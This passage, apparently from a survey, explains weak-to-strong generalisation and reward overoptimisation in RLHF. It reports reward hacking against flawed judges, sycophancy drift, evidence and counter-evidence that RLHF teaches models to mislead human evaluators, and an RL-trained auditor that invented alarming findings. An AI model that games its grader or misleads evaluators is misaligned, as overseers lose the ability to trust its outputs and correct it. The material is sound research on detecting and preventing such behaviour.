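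Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training small language models (50 million parameters) to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data gave the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths, to get a rating of its own.

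At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player they had learned from. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. These results fit the way weak players lose, which is to play reasonable moves for a while and then blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often sound.

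Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its players' mistakes were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the mistakes that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player are not random. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But most middlegame positions occur only once, so this measurement leaves out much of the game, and the explanation is still a hypothesis.

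Averaging can also combine judges who know different things. Suppose one of five judges knows the answer to a question with ten options and the other four guess. The right answer then gets 28% of the labels and each wrong answer only 8%, so a student that gives the most common answer is right. A different judge may know the answer to another question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from skill denoising, the removal of random mistakes. Both depend on the wrong answers being scattered.

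Many developers have only one grader. Zhang and colleagues' proof also covers a single expert who makes random mistakes. But a reward model always gives the same input the same score, so its errors can average out only if it scores some inputs too high and similar ones too low.

Adding more AI judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges:

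$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average error correlation. However many judges of this kind a developer adds, *n*<sub>eff</sub> can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one item in the whole set. About half of these shared failures came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of items. Training a student on the panel's majority verdict would encourage the same overuse.

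### Errors the student cannot represent

Imagine a valuer who prices houses, and a student that learns to predict the valuations from floor area and age alone. The valuer prices houses with red doors too high and all others too low, in such a way that the mistakes cancel on average. The student has no information about doors. If door colour is unrelated to floor area and age, the student can't reproduce the mistake, and with enough examples its predictions are the same as if the valuer had not made it. But if the valuer also overprices large houses, the student can represent that mistake and copies it in full. (If red doors are more common on large houses, the student picks up part of the door mistake too, as an extra premium on size.)

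Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their main case, the student is a pretrained network whose internal features stay fixed while training adjusts only the last layer, so it can express any weighted sum of those features and nothing else.

Let *f* be the true answer and let the supervisor's labels be *g* = *f* + *e*, where *e* is its error. Write ‖*e*‖² for the average of the squared error over all inputs. With squared-error loss and plenty of labels, training finds the expressible function closest to *g*. Geometrically, this is a projection, like the shadow of a point on a flat surface. It splits the error into an expressible part, *e*<sub>in</sub>, and an inexpressible part, *e*<sub>out</sub>. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

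$$\|e\|^2 = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

If the true answer is itself expressible, the projection leaves it unchanged. The student therefore learns *f* + *e*<sub>in</sub>, and its error is ‖*e*<sub>in</sub>‖². The difference between the student and the labels it trained on is *e*<sub>out</sub>, and the average square of this difference is called the misfit. Substituting into the equation above gives

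$$\text{student's error} = \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

So the student's gain over its supervisor exactly equals the amount by which it failed to fit the labels. Charikar and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, that the gain is at least as large as this misfit if the functions the student can express form a convex set (one that contains every weighted average of its members).

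Two supervisors can be equally accurate and still produce very different students. Both supervisors below have a total squared error of 5:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Expressible error | 1 | 4 |
| Inexpressible error | 4 | 1 |
| Student's error if the true answer is expressible | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error if the floor is 2 | 3 | 6 |

The last row covers a student that can't fully express the true answer. Even correct labels would leave it with some error, called the floor. The student's total error is the floor plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can express. With a floor of 2, a student of supervisor A has an error of 3 and improves on its supervisor, while a student of supervisor B has an error of 6 and does worse than its supervisor. This example comes from Li and Cai.

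A floor also makes misfit an unreliable measure of gain, because the student may disagree with a correct label that it can't express. Charikar and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on artificial tasks. When a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, the student's gain almost exactly equalled its misfit. When they swapped the networks, the student did worse than its supervisor by almost exactly the misfit. A developer who sees only that a student disagrees with its grader can't tell whether the student is better or worse than the grader.

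They also tested the theory on real data about the properties of molecules, with a pretrained model called MolBERT as the student and much smaller models as supervisors. The gain again followed the misfit. This suggests that one could choose among students trained by different supervisors by subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picking the student with the smallest result. With eight supervisors on one dataset, this rule picked the best student but underestimated its error, giving 0.90 when the actual error was 1.07. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, which takes correct labels to measure.

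The theorem covers squared error, whereas most language models train on cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to classification, though they still need a convex set of functions or an approximation to one. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both this requirement and the assumption that the true answer is expressible. Their result is

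$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + \varepsilon$$

with each term averaged over the randomness in training. The extra term ε disappears if the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. This brings the argument back to averaging, since a student close to the average supervisor has lost the errors peculiar to its own.

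These results are an odd explanation for why *strong* students do well, because in the theorem the student benefits from what it can't represent. A student that could represent everything would inherit every error. A large language model with all its weights open to training can represent almost any error that a human rater makes, so how quickly it learns each error is more relevant than whether it can represent it.

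### Errors that training does not reach

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, learns some patterns much faster than others. For a linear student that starts from zero, the share of a pattern it has learned after training for time *t* is

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

where ψ measures how strong the pattern is in the student's features. Take one pattern with ψ = 1 and another with ψ = 0.01. At *t* = 5 the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second, and by *t* = 500 it has learned over 99% of both. If the true answer consists of the first pattern and the supervisor's error of the second, stopping at *t* = 5 gives a student that is almost entirely right. If they are the other way round, stopping early preserves the error and loses the answer.

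In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) studied networks with so many more parameters than training examples that they can fit any labels. They proved that, for suitably structured data, such a network at first fits only the correct labels, and its weights must move far from their starting values before it can fit the wrong ones.

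Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how much stopping training early can reduce a student's error. Their supervisor is a narrow network trained as well as its size allows, and their student is an infinitely wide network. If error is scaled so that a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the student's error can be no lower than the square of the supervisor's. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01.

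Their formulas for a simple target show why a student's error can be as low as roughly the square of its supervisor's. A supervisor with a squared error of 0.1 captures on average 90% of the target's strength. The missing 10% contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to that error, and stray patterns that depend on the supervisor's random features contribute the other 0.09. A student that stops training at the right time can avoid nearly all of the stray patterns, but it can't restore the missing 10% because that part is absent from the labels. If it keeps training, it learns the stray patterns too and ends up with its supervisor's error of 0.1. If the supervisor has learned nothing about the target, its error is 1, and no stopping time gives the student a lower error because 1² is also 1.

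When the target has several parts, the best stopping time for one may be wrong for another, and the gain can be smaller. (The results for this particular network also rest on an unproved assumption that its random features behave like Gaussian ones, although simulations matched the formulas closely.)

Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, can have a similar effect by making the student less likely to fit weak patterns. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that a suitably regularised student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as the models and data grow. This does not hold for linear regression without a penalty.

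All of these students are linear or start from fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses networks that learn their own features. Its data resemble pictures of dogs in which the face is easy to recognise and the tail is hard. The supervisor can use only the face, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail. But many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels those correctly from the face. The student can learn from these pictures what a tail looks like and then classify the ones on which the supervisor guesses. With plenty of data, the student's error on new pictures came close to zero while its predictions still differed from many of the supervisor's labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose again to near the supervisor's.

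*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a less favourable result, in which a pretrained student's performance improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the noise in the supervisor's labels. Even the initial improvement requires an informative supervisor and a detectable signal about the task from pretraining.

### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

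A student can also avoid inheriting some of its supervisor's errors without early stopping or regularisation, even when it is no more capable than the supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove this in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their supervisor and student are linear models with *p* adjustable weights each, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The supervisor learns from correct labels with noise added, and the student learns from the supervisor's labels on *m* new inputs.

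If *m* is at least *p*, the labels determine every weight and the student copies its supervisor exactly. If *m* is smaller, many settings of the weights fit the labels perfectly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights. The student then keeps only part of what the supervisor learned, keeping more of it in directions where the inputs vary more. The student improves on the supervisor if the part it loses contains more error than useful signal.

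The gain depends on the inputs varying more in some directions than others. If they vary equally in all directions, the student keeps the same fraction of signal and error, *m/p* on average, and can't do better than its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore study inputs whose variance in the *i*-th direction is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>α</sup>. In very large models with α between 1 and 2, the student beats its supervisor for any fixed *m/p* below one. When α is between 2 and about 2.4, *m/p* must also exceed a certain threshold. In both cases, very small label sets can fail. For example, a student with only one label loses more signal than error if the supervisor's own training labels had little noise.

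They also considered a student with more features than its supervisor. In that case, the number of labels or the number of features, whichever is scarcer, limits how much of the supervisor's error the student copies, and the other can grow without harm. The effect of adding labels therefore depends on which is scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to Busbridge and colleagues' (2025) large distillation experiments on language models, in which adding labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage.

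These results suggest that a student is most likely to inherit errors that are consistent, easy for it to represent and quick to learn. A human rater's preference for long answers meets all three conditions, because it doesn't cancel out across examples, any language model can represent length, and the pattern is strong enough to learn early. A student is least likely to inherit errors that are specific to a few unusual inputs or that depend on internal features of the supervisor that the student doesn't share.

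### Choosing a supervisor without correct labels

If a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student picks up, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. A supervisor with a squared error of 10, of which the student can express only 1, produces a better student than a supervisor with a squared error of 4, all of which the student can express. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

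A developer can't, in general, find the best supervisor by running all the candidates on a huge set of unlabelled inputs, training a student on each one's labels and comparing the results. Suppose one valuer adds £3,000 for each square metre of floor area and another adds £2,000. Each valuer would give the same valuations, and produce the same student, whichever of the two rates was right. Comparing the results shows where the valuers disagree, but not which of them is wrong, and it doesn't reveal errors they share.

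Li and Cai give an exact example with two supervisors and two possible sets of true answers. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical in both cases. In one case, the first supervisor's student has a squared error of 4.25 and the second's has 8.25. In the other, these errors are reversed. Training on the first supervisor increases the error by 1 in one case and reduces it by 3 in the other. Any method that uses only unlabelled data will be wrong about whether to train on the first supervisor at least half the time in one of the two cases.

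A few correct labels can greatly help a developer choose how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The developer needs to know only how the truth relates to the *differences* between the supervisors' students. With *m* supervisors, that is at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers, however large the student is. The extra error from choosing imperfect weights is roughly proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of correct labels.

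These results assume squared error and a single linear learner, with training settings that don't depend on the labels. Training only the last layer of a network can meet these assumptions, but ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model doesn't. Li and Cai ran all their experiments on synthetic data and leave open how often a real supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value.

### Do differences between models predict the gain?

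The experiments by Goel and colleagues provide a test on real language models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Before training, Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar each supervisor's mistakes were to the student's. Students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less similar to their own.

The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of it came from differences in accuracy. A supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student will both differ from it more and be able to improve it more. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation fell to −0.35, which was still statistically significant but means that similarity explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. The correlation also doesn't show that similarity itself reduces the gain. To test that, researchers would have to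 make a model less similar without changing its ability, and Goel and colleagues note that nobody has a good way to do this.

On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors and 86.3% for students trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered was about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. A student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly, and those correct answers must have come from its earlier training. They then looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge it gained from the supervisor.

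The results broadly agree with the theory but don't test the projection formula. Goel and colleagues measured similarity before training, whereas misfit is the disagreement that remains afterwards. The student and supervisor can make different mistakes before training even if the student could easily learn all of the supervisor's. Computing CAPA also still requires correct labels, because it adjusts for each model's accuracy.

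Similarity is therefore a rough way for a developer to choose between supervisors, but it is a single number for a whole dataset, so it can't predict whether a student will inherit a particular error. When the supervisor was wrong and a student trained on correct labels was right, the weakly trained student gave the wrong answer 28.1% of the time. To learn whether those failures include a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, the developer has to test for it directly, for example with pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

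## Deciding how hard to optimise against a fixed score

Unlike a student model trained to copy labels, a policy in reinforcement learning receives scores only for the outputs it produces, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. The policy never has to learn how the grader would score other outputs. But if the grader overrates some kind of output that the policy occasionally produces, training can make that kind more common, even if the policy has no internal model of the grader.

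The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as ordinary supervised training with a different loss. In supervised training, a model that copies its grader perfectly is as good as the grader, but a policy optimised too hard against the grader's score can end up worse than before training, even if the grader was nearly always right about the policy's initial outputs. Developers call this overoptimisation, and to avoid it they have to decide how hard to optimise.

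### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from its starting point π₀:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on outputs that π₀ rarely produced. Its unit is the nat. The developer chooses a price β for each nat and trains the policy to maximise

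$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *r*(*y*) is the score of output *y*. This problem has an exact solution. Take the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

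The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. (Some papers define β the other way up, as the strength of optimisation and not the price of moving.)

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a joke, and the reward model scores those answers 0.5 higher than otherwise similar ones. With β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies their weight by e⁵, or about 148. The joking answers now have a weight of 0.02 × 148 = 2.97 against 0.98 for the rest, so their share is 2.97 / 3.95, or about 75%. The same bonus has very different effects at other values of β:

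| β | Multiplier | Share of answers with a joke |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to β, even though 0.5 may look negligible next to the ordinary spread of scores. The bonus can also arise without anyone intending it.

The share also grows unevenly. As the developer increases 1/β, a trait's frequency changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the score under the current policy. This rate is *p*(1 − *p*)*g* for a trait with frequency *p* and an average score advantage *g*. With *g* = 0.5, the rate is 0.0098 when 2% of answers contain a joke and 0.125 when half do, about 13 times as fast. A developer who checks early may find the trait barely more common and wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

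Covariance also lets a trait spread even if it does nothing to raise the score. If jokes happened to appear mostly in correct answers, rewarding correctness would at first make jokes more common too. Shapira and colleagues analysed sycophancy in this way and found that the direction of drift depends on the covariance, in the starting model, between agreeing with the user and the learned reward, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

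Real training involves more factors than this formula includes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about why traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and the framework gives researchers quantities to test them with. The aim is to find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait.

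The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an output that model never produces stays at zero however well it would score. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found, in experiments on reasoning, that reinforcement learning worked largely by selecting among strategies the model had seen in pretraining and applying different ones to different problems. Improving a strategy was sometimes a secondary effect. The grader flaws a policy can exploit therefore depend partly on what the model could already do before this training.

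### Errors too rare to notice beforehand

Developers usually validate a reward model on ordinary outputs, where a rare error barely affects the results. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two start with a probability of 49% each and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third starts with a probability of 2% and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Across ordinary samples the score still correlates positively with acceptability, so the reward model looks useful. Optimisation then moves probability to the third output.

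Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculated how many expert labels it would take to catch such errors. Their simplified setup has one good output and many bad ones. Suppose the starting model produces a bad output 1% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds. An expert and an AI judge would both score the good output 0, but the expert would give a bad one −1 and the judge gives it +0.5. On ordinary samples the judge's average squared error is only 0.01 × 1.5² = 0.0225. Yet with β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the judge's scores produces bad outputs 99.6% of the time.

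Suppose experts label some outputs and correct the judge's score for only those. If the outputs come from the starting model, 99% of the labels go to the good output. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even with 186,000 labels, the trained policy would, with 95% probability, produce bad outputs at least 73% of the time. A dozen unlabelled kinds of bad output out of 1,000 are enough to cause this.

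Their alternative, envelope sampling, needs about 20,000 labels to find every bad kind of output with the same probability, provided it allows for large enough errors in the judge. The developer draws outputs from a model already optimised against the flawed judge, keeps each with a probability that is higher for outputs the model produces less often, and sends those kept to the experts. The developer then revises the judge before running the final training. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, labels on envelope samples reduced the exploitation, while labels on ordinary samples left it in place.

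The label counts are probably too high for real judges, since a developer who sees a few bad outputs can rewrite the judge's criteria to cover similar ones. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the expert's scores lie within a set distance of the judge's. Developers typically can't verify this, as Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge. Even without the theorem, expert time is better spent on outputs that optimisation would favour than on a random sample of the model's current outputs.

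Rarity offers some protection, because training can reinforce only outputs that the policy samples. If an exploitable output occurs once in a million samples and training draws 100,000, the chance of seeing it is less than 10%. This protection weakens if outputs partway towards the error also score slightly better, because reinforcing each one makes the next more likely.

A KL penalty can also fail when a few outputs have enormous scores. Suppose an output has a starting probability of one in a trillion and a score of a million. A policy that produces it once in a thousand times has an average score of at least 1,000 if other scores are non-negative, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02 nats. The other 999 outputs are as good or bad as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses the general case,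 called catastrophic Goodhart. When scores are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values are not rare enough, a policy can reach any average score within any KL budget, however small. Replacing KL with Rényi divergence prevents this under certain conditions on the tails. Capping the score is a simpler defence, and a checker that awards only 0 or 1 already avoids this particular problem.

### How true quality rises and then falls

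The formula gives the best policy for a score, but not how good that policy really is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a setup that later researchers have often reused. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and checked the gold score at each stage.

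They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers.

With both methods the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

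$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. They chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they checked it up to *n* = 60,000.

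The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. This happens at *d* = α/2β, where the reward gain is α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or roughly the best of 1,400 answers, and the gain is 1.25. At *d* = 5 the gain is back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

How much a developer loses by missing the peak turns out not to depend on α or β, as long as the curves hold:

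| KL spent, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-*n* | Share of peak gain, RL |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A developer unsure where the peak lies should therefore err towards stopping early. Stopping at a quarter of the best KL loses a modest part of the gain, while continuing to four times the best KL can lose all of it.

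Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. The larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one's. This was surprising, because a more capable model might be expected to exploit its grader sooner. The result comes from only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current models.

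Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's score can't explain the fall in gold score, as Gao and colleagues point out. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus such noise, and quality is also normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, an answer scoring 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, but a higher score still always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to systematic errors that appear once the policy leaves the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, a reward model trained only on short and medium answers may have learned to score longer answers higher, and it will keep doing so for answers that are far too long.

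### What later experiments have confirmed and changed

Quality also rises and then falls with some methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

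AI judges that score answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric, have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions and tested it on a different, harder set. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A science run lost 22 points from its peak within the same 600 steps. In the last 200 steps of the medical run, the reward on the training questions averaged 98%, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed the decline.

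Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the possible answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the expected gain is at most

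$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from optimisation, since a policy that has moved only *K* nats can't have become very selective. The second comes from the data. *M* comparisons can mention at most 2*M* answers, and the policy has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*. The highest of many normally distributed numbers grows only with the square root of the logarithm of how many there are.

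The bound suggests that collecting more preference data yields little for the effort. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The recommended budget, *K*, also grows slowly, because it should rise in step with the logarithm of *M*. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising *K* by about 2.3 nats, whatever *p* is.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, and the curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two for that proxy, but growth in direct proportion to *M* explained only 57%. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's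 true preference.

Their theory predicts where the gain stops growing, but not where harm begins. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers expected quality. A trained reward model is not the best possible estimate, so optimising it harder can lower quality. The experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy, and the labels came from a model instead of people. The logarithmic rule is useful for adjusting a working budget when the amount of data changes, but it can't supply the first budget because nobody knows *p* for a real dataset.

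*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the damage depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, because that is where optimisation ends up. Earlier analyses instead related the damage to how far the proxy deviates from the true reward overall. A reward model that separates bad answers from mediocre ones perfectly, but ranks good and excellent ones at random, may have high average agreement with people and still be of little use for training a strong policy.

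### Does human feedback teach models to mislead?

In all these experiments the gold standard was another model. When people are the graders, the corresponding worry is that a policy will learn to persuade them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported evidence of this in models trained to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Training made the models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no more accurate. Wen and colleagues presented the effect as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF.

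*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, disputes that the training was ordinary. In the story task, the policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. But the code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. After training, each policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the programs to 384 tokens (word fragments).

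Under these conditions, the policy usually couldn't produce the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so almost the only way to raise the score was to argue in a more persuasive style.

The re-examination reran one setting, the story task with a general reward model. With the full stories restored, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning before each answer, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When the re-examination cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text mattered a lot. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't by itself explain the original decline. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must have contributed, and no experiment separated those two.

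Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often lack the full context too. According to the re-examination, their paper doesn't mention the truncation. The re-examination did not repeat the human study, the setting with a reward model trained for the task, or the programming experiment, so the human results stand as observations of that set-up. They are evidence about graders who can't check an answer and policies that can't work it out, but they are little evidence of how often standard RLHF produces misleading answers when both have the material they need.

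The re-examination accepts that optimising for human approval generally creates an incentive to mislead, and notes that deployed systems have already misled people as a result. But those systems were trained on feedback from users, which it distinguishes from the annotator feedback used in standard RLHF. Before training, a developer can check for the specific conditions in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If the grader's input doesn't contain enough information to tell a right answer from a wrong one, or the policy's input doesn't contain enough to find the right answer, more optimisation will mostly improve how answers are presented.

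### When to stop

The easiest rule to apply is a KL budget fixed in advance, because developers can compute KL without any labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A budget also doesn't carry over between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting quality. A small, well-aimed change can also do a lot of damage within a small budget.

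A safer approach is to save checkpoints during training, have a better grader judge held-out answers from each, and keep the best. The obstacle is the number of judgements needed. The medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* averaged 3 points below its peak late in training. If each judgement were pass or fail, each checkpoint would need about 1,900 judgements for a drop of that size to be twice its standard error, or fewer if both checkpoints answered the same questions. Picking the highest of many noisy results also favours lucky checkpoints, so the winner needs a second test on fresh questions. The better grader can also be wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and points out that nobody can observe true quality directly.

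A second AI judge, kept out of training, is a cheaper way to detect when a policy is exploiting the training judge. If the training score keeps rising while the second judge's score levels off, the policy has probably started to exploit the first judge. If both scores keep rising, that is much weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the first judge, because AI judges share many of their errors, as Kohli's nine judges did. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores.

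Some developers change the score instead of stopping sooner. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation on its own, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. They also had to include harmless targets in training to keep false alarms low, which suggests that comparison alone still rewarded some false alarms.

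The other option is to stop, collect new labels on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds then adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold score. At the distance where a single round peaks, the gold score is β*d*, so four rounds would multiply it by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. They did not test this estimate and expected it to fail for very short rounds. Under the same assumptions, new rounds do not reduce the part of the gap that comes from random noise in the proxy.

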